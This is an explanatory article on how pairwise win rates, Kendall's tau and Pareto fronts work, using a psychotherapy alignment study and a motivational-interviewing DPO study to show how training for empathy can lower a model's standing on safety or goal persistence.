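# Why language model rankings reverse between quality criteria such as empathy and safety

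## How models are ranked and what a reversal is

Researchers and companies often rank language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by how often one model's answers beat another's. The order can change depending on which quality a judge is comparing. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on questions from people seeking mental health support. The model the researchers had trained only for empathy came first on empathy and fourth on safety.

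Both ranks come from the same 600 questions and the same kind of judge. Only the criterion changed. The criterion, which some papers call a dimension, is the one quality on which the judge compared the answers.

### One comparison, step by step

In a pairwise evaluation, every model answers the same set of questions. The evaluator then gives a judge, either a person or another language model, one question, two models' answers and the name of a criterion. The answers appear in random order as Response A and Response B, without the models' names. The judge picks the answer that is better on that criterion or, if the rules allow it, declares a tie. The evaluator repeats this for every question and every pair of models, then starts again with the next criterion.

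The counselling study used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge and had it play 50 patients whose profiles came from a survey of real people. For each question and each pair of models, 25 simulated patients saw the answers in one order and 25 in the other, and the majority of the 50 decided the winner. Seven models make 21 pairs, so judging one criterion across all the questions took 630,000 verdicts. That volume is a large part of why language models do so much of this judging.

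The order of the answers needs randomizing because many judges favor one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three language models by having them judge the same pairs of text summaries in both orders. Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave 908 verdicts that depended on the order; it chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those cases and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases and a much weaker preference for one position. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), two small models gave inconsistent verdicts when the answers were swapped, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25% of pairs and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 76%. Randomizing the order doesn't remove the bias, but it spreads the benefit evenly across the models being ranked. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) instead had the judge compare every pair in both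 orders and averaged the results.

Wang and Deng (2026) argue in *DashArena*, a benchmark that ranks models by the data dashboards they build, that marking each answer out of ten only works if a seven means the same thing on every task, easy or hard. A judge who compares two answers to the same task doesn't need a fixed scale, but the verdict is purely relative. The clinicians who checked a sample of the counselling results could also choose "Both equally good/bad", and such a tie looks the same in the data whether both answers were excellent or both were dangerous.

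### From verdicts to a ranking

A model's head-to-head win rate against one named opponent is the share of questions on which its answer beats that opponent's answer, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. Its average win rate is the mean of its head-to-head win rates on one criterion over all its opponents. For $M$ models:

$$W_{jk} = \frac{\text{wins of } j \text{ over } k + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{number of questions}} \qquad\qquad \overline{W}_j = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k \neq j} W_{jk}$$

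*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) defines both rates this way for forecasting models. *GenArena* (2026), which ranks image generators, calls it standard practice to count a tie as half a win.

In an invented example, models A, B and C answer the same 100 questions. A beats B on 60 questions, loses on 30 and ties on 10, so its head-to-head win rate against B is 65%. A beats C on 80 and loses on 20. B beats C on 50, loses on 40 and ties on 10.

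| | against A | against B | against C | average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 65% | 80% | 72.5% |
| B | 35% | – | 55% | 45% |
| C | 20% | 45% | – | 32.5% |

The last column adds up to 150%, or 1.5, which is half the number of models. Each pair of models shares exactly one point on each question, so $W_{jk}$ and $W_{kj}$ always add up to 1. There are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs and every average divides by $M-1$, so the total is $M/2$ whatever the answers were like.

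Average win rates measure a model's standing within a group. If all three models became far safer but kept their order and margins, their average win rates on safety would not change. A model can also rank low on safety and still be safer than the model its developers started from. If they train four versions and all four are safer than the original, one of the four still ranks last. Average win rates also depend on the opponent pool, which is the group of models over which the average is taken. Removing C from the table lowers B's average win rate from 45% to 35%, even though B's answers have not changed. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), this dependence was one reason HELM, a widely used suite of language model tests, replaced win rates with mean scores in its 2025 edition.

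Papers calculate win rates differently, so their percentages may not be directly comparable. Gordienko and colleagues count each model as one of its own opponents and give both sides a full win for a tie. With three models and no ties between them, the win rates then add up to 2 instead of 1.5.

Some leaderboards don't compare every pair of models. AlpacaEval, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions, compares every model with a single fixed opponent, and Xu and colleagues found that the ranking shifted when they changed that opponent. Other leaderboards turn the verdicts into strength scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes it as the common way to model such comparisons. Unlike a plain win rate, a Bradley–Terry score can rise more for a win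 against a strong opponent than for a win against a weak one. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark, notes that the two rankings can differ slightly for this reason. They give the same order when every model meets every other equally often. Wang and Deng tried both methods on seven models and a human baseline and got the same ranking.

### Two different averages

Averaging win rates over opponents, as in the table above, gives a separate ranking for each criterion, so a reversal between empathy and safety stays visible. Averaging over criteria combines each model's results into one figure, which can hide the reversal. Suppose one model has an average win rate of 90% on empathy and 40% on safety, and another has 65% on both. Both models average 65% overall, and that figure doesn't show that the first is much weaker on safety.

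Benchmarks often compare models on each task and combine the results into one score. The "mean win rate" that Gordienko and colleagues analyse, for example, is the share of models that a given model matches or beats on each task, averaged across tasks. Averaging loses little information if the tasks all test roughly the same ability. But if one tests warmth and another tests whether the model detects a suicide risk, the average depends on how much weight each gets, and benchmarks usually weight them equally without anyone having argued for it.

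A judge can also merge criteria without arithmetic by giving an overall preference, a single verdict on which answer is better with no criterion named. Wang and Deng chose this for their dashboards because viewers legitimately differ in how they trade analytical coverage against visual clarity, and they did not want to prescribe universal weights. That seems a fair reason, but each verdict still depends on how the judge weighs the criteria, and a reader cannot inspect those weights.

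### Reversals and Kendall's tau

A reversal occurs when model A ranks above model B on one criterion and below it on another. It is a fact about a pair of models, so two rankings can contain one reversal, several, or none. Here are four more invented models with their average win rates (each column adds up to 200%, as it must for four models):

| | empathy | safety |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 40% |
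| Q | 60% | 70% |
| R | 40% | 60% |
| S | 20% | 30% |

The empathy order is P, Q, R, S and the safety order is Q, R, P, S. Four models make six pairs. P ranks above Q on empathy but below it on safety, which is a reversal. The same is true of P and R. The other four pairs (P and S, Q and R, Q and S, R and S) keep their order.

Kendall's tau condenses this into one number: the pairs in the same order, minus the pairs in opposite order, divided by all pairs. For the four models it is

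$$\tau = \frac{4-2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

A tau of 1 means that the two rankings are identical. A tau of −1 means that every pair has changed order, so that one ranking is the other upside down, and only this counts as a complete reversal. For P, Q, R and S it would take the safety order S, R, Q, P. (Beikzadeh and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, in a figure caption, for two rankings in which some pairs keep their order.)

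In the example, the top model on empathy drops to third on safety, but tau is still positive. A published tau can also be positive when the top model changes, because tau gives every pair of models the same weight. A swap between the two worst models lowers it as much as a swap between the two best. Tau also ignores margins, so Q's 30-point lead over P on safety produces the same tau as a lead of a tenth of a point would.

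Researchers also use tau to compare two judges or two leaderboards. Wang and Deng had two different models judge the dashboards of eight competitors, including the human baseline. The judges ordered 26 of the 28 pairs the same way, so tau is (26 − 2)/28, or 0.857. Xu and colleagues checked rankings of 20 models against Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on anonymous answers. Tau was 0.821 when they compared each model with one fixed opponent, and 0.863 when they compared every pair of models and computed Bradley–Terry scores. This means that about 17 and 13 of the 190 pairs, respectively, were in a different order from Chatbot Arena's. These figures give some sense of how much two rankings can differ when the judge or procedure changes but the criterion stays the same.

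### The Pareto front

Tau describes two rankings as a whole, while the Pareto front shows which individual models are still worth considering. A model is on the front if no other model is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Anyone who cares only about those criteria can rule out the rest.

Among the four invented models, Q beats R on both criteria, and P, Q and R all beat S on both, so neither R nor S is on the front. P has the best empathy figure and Q has the best safety figure, so neither beats the other on both criteria, and the front consists of P and Q.

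With two criteria and no ties, a pair of models either keeps its order, so one model is better on both criteria, or reverses, so each model is better on one. If no pairs reverse, the front contains a single model, and if all pairs reverse, it contains every model. When only some pairs reverse, a model can be part of a reversal and still not be on the front. R, for example, reverses with P but is worse than Q on both criteria. The front also doesn't determine whether to choose P or Q. Somebody has to decide how much safety a gain in empathy is worth, or set a minimum on one of the two.

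### How training moves a model in the rankings

Developers usually start with a model that already writes fluent text and train it further to give the answers they want. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on examples of good answers, which makes similar answers more likely. This training includes no examples of what to avoid.

Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on these pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, first uses such pairs to train a separate reward model that can score any answer. The language model then writes new answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

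Reward models are useful even without reinforcement learning, because they can add a criterion that the training pairs don't cover. Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) trains on pairs for one criterion and adjusts the training using reward model scores for the others.

The counselling study used all of these except reinforcement learning. Simulated patients ranked five answers to each of 2,379 training questions, separately for each criterion. DPO used the answers ranked highest on empathy as the preferred answers and those ranked lowest as the rejected ones, while supervised fine-tuning used only the preferred answers. Beikzadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model for each criterion, which picked the preferred answer of a pair 81% to 93% of the time on data held back for checking.

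Papers of this kind call the resulting models "aligned", meaning that developers have trained them towards preferences that somebody stated. This is much narrower than the word's use in wider debates about AI safety, where it can mean that a system's goals match what people intend. Since people or simulated patients state their preferences one criterion at a time, a model can be aligned to one criterion and not to another. The most empathetic of five answers may not be the safest, and training on the empathy pairs alone gives the model no direct information about which answers the same judges would have called safe.

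## The counselling experiment in which the most empathetic model came fourth on safety

Beikzadeh and colleagues wanted a counselling model that patients would find empathetic and clinicians would accept as safe, and they doubted that training for one quality at a time would produce it. The first phase of their study compared seven models on empathy and safety, and found the reversal. In the second phase, they took the training method they thought had worked best and extended it from two criteria to six.

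In the study, empathy means validation, emotional understanding and compassion. Safety means preventing harm, recognizing a crisis, staying within the limits of one's competence and protecting vulnerable people. An answer that validates someone's hopelessness without asking whether they are in danger could score well on empathy and badly on safety.

### The survey and the simulated patients

The researchers surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder within the previous two years. Of these, 124 were students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and 211 came through Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research. Participants described their diagnoses, symptoms, treatment and attitudes to AI, and ranked five qualities they might want from therapy: empathy, active listening, trust and rapport, respect for the patient's autonomy, and support for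 changes the patient wants to make. Most (62.7%) ranked empathy first.

The five criteria that patients said they valued included empathy but not safety. The researchers added safety on clinical grounds, as a requirement that applies whatever patients prefer.

The researchers selected 150 of the 335 participants who had given complete, consistent survey answers and who together covered a wide range of backgrounds. They turned each person's answers into a written profile, or persona, and used 100 for training and 50 for testing. A sample profile in the paper, with details invented to protect participants' privacy, describes a man aged 35 to 44 with moderate depression and anxiety who is not in treatment. He strongly believes that language models should complement human therapists, not replace them. He rates the importance of empathy at 4 out of 5 and of trust at 4.5. The researchers gave GPT-5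 a profile like this one and instructed it to play the patient.

The sample profile doesn't rate how important safety is to the patient. GPT-5 therefore had little information for judging safety as this particular patient would, and its judgments probably reflect mostly its own standard for a safe answer.

### Where the training preferences came from

The questions were real posts by people seeking help in Reddit's mental health forums, taken from a public collection called EPITOME. After removing duplicates and posts that were too short or too long, the researchers had 2,979 left. They set aside 600 for the test and used the other 2,379 for training. The posts averaged about 183 characters, or two or three sentences, and the models had no other information about the person.

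Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model, wrote five answers to every training question, 11,895 in total. For each question, 50 of the 100 training personas ranked the five answers from best to worst on each criterion. An answer received 10 points for each first place, 5 for second, 0 for third, −5 for fourth and −10 for last. The training pair used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one.

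This scoring favors answers that nobody dislikes. An answer that 30 personas rank first and 20 rank last gets 100 points, while one that all 50 rank second gets 250.

The pairs were also limited by Mistral's ability, because the "safest" answer to a question was only the safest of five attempts by that one small model. If all five missed a warning sign, the pair contained no example of noticing it.

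### The seven models

The researchers did no further training on two of the seven models. One was the Mistral model that was the base for all the training. The other was GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, which they included to show how a general model would do without counselling training.

They then trained five versions of the base:

- **DPO_Empathy**, the empathy-only model, learned by DPO from the empathy pairs alone.
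- **SFT_Empathy** learned by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the same pairs, without the rejected ones.
- **MODPO_Empathy**, the empathy-and-safety model, learned by MODPO from the empathy pairs and a safety reward model, with equal weight on the two criteria.
- **Joint-Loss DPO**, a method of the researchers' own, used an empathy pair and a safety pair together and combined them in a single training objective.
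- **DPO_Soup** was a merger. The researchers trained one model on empathy pairs and another on safety pairs, then combined the parameters of the two.

The seven models compared did not include DPO_Safety, the safety half of that merger. The study therefore shows how a model trained for empathy alone ranks on safety, but not how a model trained for safety alone ranks on empathy. A low empathy ranking for DPO_Safety would have suggested that training for either criterion tends to weaken the other, while a high one would have suggested that safety training also produces some empathy.

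### The results on empathy and safety

The paper's text gives the average win rates of the five trained models over the 600 test questions:

| Model | Trained for | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO_Empathy (empathy-only) | empathy | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO_Empathy (empathy-and-safety) | both | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Joint-Loss DPO | both | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| DPO_Soup | both | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| SFT_Empathy | empathy | 20.9% | 44.8% |

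The empathy-only model beat its opponents on an average of about 562 of the 600 questions for empathy and about 287 for safety. It leads the empathy-and-safety model by 16 points on empathy but trails it by 14.8 points on safety.

The paper shows the averages for the base model and GPT-4o only in charts, but the other five models' averages limit how high they can be. If a tie counts as half a win, the average win rates of all seven models must add up to 350%. The five trained models account for 315.4 points on empathy, which leaves 34.6 for the base model and GPT-4o together, and 276.3 on safety, which leaves 73.7. If ties counted for neither side, even less would be left. Both models must therefore rank below DPO_Soup on empathy. They also rank below the empathy-only model on safety, since it came fourth and the three models above it are all in the table.

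GPT-4o ranked low on both criteria, which is surprising because it is much larger than the trained models. This may be partly because GPT-5 was the judge. Unlike GPT-4o, each trained model had learned from GPT-5's preferences about this kind of question. GPT-4o's ranking is therefore weak evidence of how a general model would do under a judge whose preferences none of the competitors had trained on.

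The five trained models differ far more on empathy than on safety. Their empathy averages span about 73 points, from 20.9% to 93.6% for the empathy-only model, while their safety averages are within 18 points of each other. Joint-Loss DPO has the highest safety average, but it still lost more than a third of its safety comparisons.

SFT_Empathy was near the bottom on both criteria. It used the same empathy preferences as the empathy-only model but finished almost 73 points behind that model on empathy. Training for empathy therefore produced a model that led on empathy and dropped on safety only when the training also included the rejected answers.

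### Was it a "complete reversal"?

SFT_Empathy ranks below the other four trained models on both criteria, so the two rankings of the seven models are not the "complete reversal" described in the caption of an appendix figure. A complete reversal would require every pair of models to change order.

The five trained models make ten pairs. Six keep their order and four change it, so tau is (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2. The four pairs that change are these:

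| Ahead on empathy | Ahead on safety | Empathy gap | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO_Empathy | MODPO_Empathy | 16.0 points | 14.8 points |
| DPO_Empathy | Joint-Loss DPO | 22.8 points | 14.9 points |
| DPO_Empathy | DPO_Soup | 41.1 points | 10.6 points |
| MODPO_Empathy | Joint-Loss DPO | 6.8 points | 0.1 points |

The last row is hardly a reversal. The researchers compared MODPO_Empathy and Joint-Loss DPO on safety using McNemar's test, which takes the questions that only one of the two models won and checks whether the split between them is more uneven than chance would produce. The result was p = 0.368, which means that if the models were equal on safety, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 37% of the time. This gives no good reason to rank either model above the other.

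The other three reversals all involve the empathy-only model, so the remaining four models rank in the same order on both criteria, except for the pair separated by that 0.1-point gap.

The caption is wrong whatever the missing averages are. The four models that lead on empathy (DPO_Empathy, MODPO_Empathy, Joint-Loss DPO and DPO_Soup) also take the first four places on safety, in a different order. SFT_Empathy, the base model and GPT-4o take the last three places on both. The 12 pairs that match a top-four model with a bottom-three model therefore keep their order. Of the six pairs within the top four, four change order and two don't. Only the three pairs among the bottom models are uncertain, so between four and seven of the 21 pairs change order, and tau for all seven models lies between 0.33 and 0.62.

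The two rankings mostly agree. Of the top four models on empathy, MODPO_Empathy stays second, Joint-Loss DPO and DPO_Soup move up, and only the empathy-only model drops, from first to fourth. That drop matters to anyone who would have chosen the top model on empathy, but the result is much narrower than the caption suggests.

### What it means to lose on safety

Beikzadeh and colleagues write on their project page that maximizing empathy "comes at the cost of safety", with the 47.8% in brackets. The data don't show that the model's answers were safe 47.8% of the time, or that training for empathy made the base model less safe, though a reader could easily take the statement to mean either.

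The 47.8% is the average share of questions on which the simulated patients judged the model's answer to be the safer of two. Three of its six opponents had been trained for safety. In a hypothetical split, a model that won 35% of its comparisons against those three and 60.6% against the other three would also average 47.8%, despite losing clearly to the safety-trained models and beating the rest.

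The empathy-only model also ranks above the base model on safety, so training for empathy may have made its answers somewhat safer. However, a higher average against the whole pool does not prove that it beats the base model head to head. The drawback the researchers describe is a missed gain. The three models trained on both criteria scored 10.6 to 14.9 points higher on safety, and the empathy-only model might have done the same if its training had included safety.

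This also means that the reversal depends on which models the researchers chose to compare. The weakness in safety showed up because they included models with safety training. If they had tested only the empathy-only model, SFT_Empathy, the base and GPT-4o, the empathy-only model would probably have come first on both criteria, with no sign of a trade-off.

The judges also did not have to say whether an answer was safe enough to send to a patient, so these results do not show how safe any model is in absolute terms.

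### The second phase

After the first phase, the researchers chose the method behind MODPO_Empathy as the best they had tried, then compared four models to find out which criteria to train on. MODPO_Survey used safety and all five qualities from the patient survey. MODPO_Survey4 used safety and four of those qualities, leaving out active listening, whose training pairs overlapped heavily with those for other criteria. MODPO_Maxim used safety and the philosopher Paul Grice's four general principles of good conversation, which concern how much to say and whether it is true, relevant and clear. The fourth model was the untrained base.

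In the second phase, the 50 test personas compared these models on overall preference and on safety, but not separately on empathy. The results therefore cannot confirm or contradict the reversal between empathy and safety, but they do show that judgments of overall preference and safety can differ widely.

MODPO_Survey had an average win rate of 74.1% on overall preference, compared with 1.1% for the base model. On safety, the win rates were 52.3% and 46.8%. MODPO_Survey leads on both criteria, so the ranking does not reverse, but its lead shrinks from 73 percentage points to 5.5.

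In the direct comparison between the two models, the simulated patients preferred MODPO_Survey overall on 99.3% of the questions, or about 596 of 600, according to Beikzadeh and colleagues. On safety, it won only about 54%, and the base model won about 46%. Even if the base model was also judged safer on every question it won overall, the majority must have preferred the answer that a majority had separately judged less safe on at least 45% of the questions, or roughly 270.

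The way the personas worked may be part of the reason. GPT-5 had to base its overall verdict on the patient's own needs and preferences. The sample profile lists how much the patient values empathy, listening, trust, change and autonomy, but not safety. A judge following such a profile has much more reason to prefer the warmer answer than the more careful one.

MODPO_Survey, trained on the therapeutic criteria, beat MODPO_Maxim, trained on Grice's principles, on 65.5% of the questions, and the paper reports a gap of 17.2 percentage points between them. But MODPO_Survey had one more criterion to learn from. MODPO_Survey4 had the same number as MODPO_Maxim, which makes it a fairer comparison, and its lead was only about 11 points if the reported gap is between average win rates. In that case, MODPO_Maxim averaged 56.9%, and MODPO_Survey4 must have averaged about 67.9% for the four models' averages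 to add up to 200%.

### Whether the training maintained safety

The researchers included safety in the training of every model in the second phase, and tested it separately to check that gains on other criteria had not reduced it. They also checked all 600 answers from MODPO_Survey and the base model for toxicity, to see whether the training had introduced harmful content. For this they used a classifier from ModelCitizens, a dataset of toxicity judgments that draws on the views of different communities, and Perspective API, a tool from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scores text for several kinds of harmful language.

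A toxicity check can catch abuse or insults, but those are not the main danger in a counselling model. A polite, kind answer can still miss a suicide risk or encourage a false belief. The safety verdicts are more relevant to such failures, and they give some support to the claim that MODPO_Survey is on average no less safe than the base model.

The results don't support the paper's stronger claim that building safety into the training objective ensures that models cannot please patients by compromising on safety. MODPO treats safety as one weighted term among several, so a large enough gain on another criterion can outweigh a loss on safety. The base model also had the safer answer on about 46% of the questions. The researchers call safety a hard constraint, which would mean rejecting any unsafe answer, however empathetic, but nothing in this training does that.

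Their practical advice is more cautious than that claim. They want therapists to review the model's drafts before patients receive them, and they say that real use would require crisis detection, a way to pass urgent cases to a human, and continuous monitoring. They also read the 74.1% as a sign that about a quarter of MODPO_Survey's answers fall short of what patients want, but an average win rate can't show that either. Two of the three opponents were close relatives of MODPO_Survey, and a patient could be satisfied with an answer that narrowly lost to one from those models.

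### Limits of the experiment

Every trained model in the study began as the same small model from 2023, and the researchers acknowledge that larger models or other model families might show different trade-offs. A stronger base model might, for example, produce five answers that all recognize a crisis, making it less risky to choose the most empathetic one, or answers so warm that the differences in empathy disappear. The experiment can't show which of these would happen.

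The judges also saw only single replies to short posts, in English and from a mostly Western setting. Some of the most serious failures in counselling develop over a conversation, as when a model agrees with a harmful belief a little more each time the user returns to it. Judges can't detect this from a single reply, or tell whether the patient felt better a month later. The researchers note that they did not measure symptoms, adherence to treatment or the relationship between patient and model over time.

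The comparison includes only one version of each model. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each method, including how far training could move a model from the base model. Some of the difference between the empathy-only model and the empathy-and-safety model could therefore come from these settings rather than the choice of criteria. Training each version several times from different random starting points would at least show how much the averages vary by chance.

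A more basic problem is that GPT-5 supplied both the training preferences and the test verdicts, although it used different personas for each. The 93.6% therefore shows how well the empathy-only model learned GPT-5's preferences about empathy. If GPT-5 tends to wrongly count effusive language as understanding, training would have made the model more effusive and the test would have scored it higher for this.

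Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) separated these roles in *Rolling With Resistance*. They also trained small models to answer people seeking help, but used three unrelated model families: one to write candidate answers, another to label them for training and a third to judge the results. They checked the labeller against experts' labels of real counselling sessions and repeated the training with three random seeds. With this design, a model can't score well just by matching the quirks of the labeller it learned from, although the judge could still share a bias with the labeller because companies train their models on similar text.

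GPT-5's double role casts more doubt on the size of the empathy lead than on the existence of the reversal. The same model judged both criteria, so the reversal shows at least that GPT-5 rates different models highest on empathy and on safety. It is still unknown whether patients or clinicians would rank the seven models the same way. The study's human raters, six clinicians and a larger group of Prolific participants, did not judge the empathy-only model. Both groups compared MODPO_Survey with the base, and the Prolific participants also compared MODPO_Survey with MODPO_Maxim.

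## How training for empathy can cost a model its place on safety

The two answers in a training pair usually differ in more than the quality being judged. The more empathetic of two replies to a desperate post may also be longer, give less advice or leave out a crisis line number. DPO raises the probability of the whole winning reply, so a model trained for empathy also learns whatever traits tend to accompany empathy in its training pairs.

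### What enters the DPO loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a quantity called the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave the DPO loss this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta d)\right], \qquad d = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

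Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained writes answer $y$ to $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began, and $d$ measures how much more the winning answer has gained than the losing one. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the pairs, and $\beta$ sets how close training keeps the model to the reference.

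The formula rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden reward and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, in the ideal result of this training, an answer's reward equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of its fraction, plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's for the same question, so the language model's own probabilities can replace the reward model.

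A push factor, $\sigma(-\beta d)$, determines how strongly each pair changes the model. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so $d$ is zero and every pair has a push factor of 0.5. The factor shrinks as the model comes to favor the winner, falling to 0.12 when $\beta d$ reaches 2.

The formula doesn't account for why an answer won or by how much. In the counselling study, one answer may have won on empathy by hundreds of points and another by ten, but both pairs started with the same weight of 0.5.

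Suppose somebody writes that they have not slept for days and that nobody would notice if they were gone. One reply describes their loneliness in detail and tells them the feeling makes sense. Another offers a sentence of sympathy, asks directly whether they are thinking of suicide and gives a number to call. If the first reply is judged more empathetic, DPO makes everything in it more likely and everything in the second less likely, including the question about suicide.

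A single pair like this has little effect, but over thousands of pairs the model learns the differences that recur between winners and losers. The effects on caution roughly cancel out if the winners are less cautious than the losers about as often as they are more cautious, but if the winners are mostly less cautious, training for empathy unintentionally makes the model less cautious too.

### A test with clients who resist change

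Chen and colleagues tested this by changing only the kind of answer that lost. They studied motivational interviewing, counselling that helps people change habits such as drinking or smoking by working with their mixed feelings. Clients usually defend the habit at some point, and the counsellor should then acknowledge their view and respect their right to choose, while keeping the possibility of change open.

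A counsellor can fail at this in two opposite ways: capitulation (dropping the subject or agreeing that no change is needed) and confrontation (arguing, warning or giving orders). The researchers therefore scored answers from 0 to 3 on each of two qualities. Goal persistence is high when an answer keeps the conversation on the change the client came to discuss. Relational attunement is high when an answer reflects what the client feels and respects their autonomy. Attunement is close to empathy. Persistence is not the same as safety, but the two overlap when the subject the counsellor must not drop is a danger to the client's health.

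Chen and colleagues took their data from AnnoMI, a collection of 133 expert-labelled transcripts of counselling demonstrations. They found 452 moments when a client argued against change, and used 298 for training, 142 for testing and 12 for development. The training and test sets covered different topics. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, they built two sets of answer pairs. The losing answer gave in to the client in one set of 499 pairs and confronted the client in the other set of 527. The winning answers in both sets came from the same pool of good answers.

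They then compared each trained model with its own base. A judge read both answers to each of the 142 test contexts and chose the one that better kept the goal alive and, separately, the one that better honored the client's autonomy. A win rate of 0.50 means no difference from the base. These are the results of penalizing confrontation on three base models:

| Base model | Confrontational answers before training | Persistence against the base | Attunement against the base |
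|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Persistence fell on all three models, in each of the nine training runs behind these averages. Attunement rose on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B but did not rise measurably on Qwen2.5-7B.

In one test context, a client says they do not drink many beers in a row, only five or six over a whole evening. The untrained Qwen3-8B replies that this can still be binge drinking and asks how the client feels about that. The trained model calls the client's remark a good point and agrees that how the drinking happens matters more than the total. Its reply is more agreeable but leaves out the warning about binge drinking. The judge's persistence score drops from 3 to 2.

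The wording of the answers changed in the same direction. Directive phrases, such as "you should" or "have you considered", appeared in 31.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers before training and 22.1% after. Such phrases can be overbearing, but they also keep the conversation on the subject. Llama-3.1-8B, which used few directive phrases to begin with, instead repeated the client's position back to them more often after training.

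This could happen even if the training pairs did not favor less persistent answers. In one pair that Chen and colleagues print, both answers score 3 on persistence. The winning answer says that not knowing where to begin must feel overwhelming and asks what matters most to the client. The losing answer tells the client to set a quit date within two weeks and look into an inpatient program. Someone checking this pair would find no conflict between the two qualities. But the losing answer is persistent through its orders and deadlines, and DPO makes both less likely.

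The decline is barely visible on the scale from 0 to 3. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.923 on persistence before training and 2.915 after one of the runs, a difference well within the margin of error. The trained model still nearly always kept to the subject, and it lost mainly when the judge compared its answer directly with the base model's.

### Why penalizing capitulation did almost nothing

When the losing answer in training was capitulation, Qwen3-8B scored 0.52 on persistence and 0.53 on attunement, neither measurably different from 0.50. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the base models capitulated before training. Qwen3-8B capitulated in only 8.5% of its answers, and the other two models did so in about 3% and 7%. Lowering the probability of an answer that a model almost never gives has little effect on its usual answers.

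For the same reason, the researchers took losing answers from the models' own failures. In an early trial, they had used only failures that another model was asked to write. The model trained with DPO learned to tell winners from losers in about 80% of those pairs, yet its answers hardly changed. The trial doesn't show whether the source of the failures was the cause, because the paper also cites the result as evidence that the training was too light, and the researchers later trained longer and at a higher learning rate.

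The capitulation result is weaker for the other two base models because they capitulated so rarely that the researchers could collect only 20 training pairs for Qwen2.5-7B and 47 for Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B, persistence fell slightly. The trained model lost 36 comparisons with the base model, won 17 and tied 89.

The base model's habits don't fully explain the loss of persistence either. Qwen2.5-7B was by far the most confrontational of the three base models, so penalizing confrontation had the most room to change its behavior, but it lost no more persistence than the others.

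Chen and colleagues conclude that training needs a signal against both failures, but their own attempt had limited success. When half of the losing answers were capitulations and half were confrontations, Qwen3-8B scored 0.42 on persistence and 0.58 on attunement, only slightly closer to the base model's scores than when all were confrontations. This fits their explanation, since examples of a failure the model rarely commits do little to balance examples of one it commits often.

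### The effect of a looser tie to the base

The results above used $\beta = 0.5$. When Chen and colleagues lowered it to 0.05, persistence on Qwen3-8B fell to 0.26 and attunement rose to 0.73.

The push factor falls to 0.12 when $\beta d = 2$. With $\beta = 0.5$, $d$ must be 4, so the odds of the winning answer over the losing one have grown about 55-fold. With $\beta = 0.05$, $d$ must be 40, and the odds must grow by a factor of more than $10^{17}$. With the smaller $\beta$, training on each pair therefore keeps changing the model long after it has learned to prefer the winner, and keeps strengthening the traits that came with winning.

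The evidence for this is one training run at each setting. An intermediate value, $\beta = 0.3$, gave the same 0.38 and 0.61 as the run at 0.5 with the same random seed, so only the loosest setting made a visible difference. Still, that difference means the size of a reversal can depend on a technical setting, as may have happened in the counselling study.

### A single sentence of instructions did better

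Attunement and persistence are compatible if some method can raise one without lowering the other. Chen and colleagues also tried leaving Qwen3-8B untrained and adding one sentence to its instructions, directing it to reflect the client's position and honor their autonomy without arguing, while keeping the session's direction open. Attunement rose to 0.81, compared with 0.61 after training, and persistence was 0.45.

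That 0.45 is not significantly below parity, although its 95% interval, from 0.37 to 0.53, includes a loss as large as the one from training. Even so, the same model could give much more attuned answers while losing no more persistence than it had lost through DPO, and possibly none. The two qualities need not conflict as much as the training results suggest.

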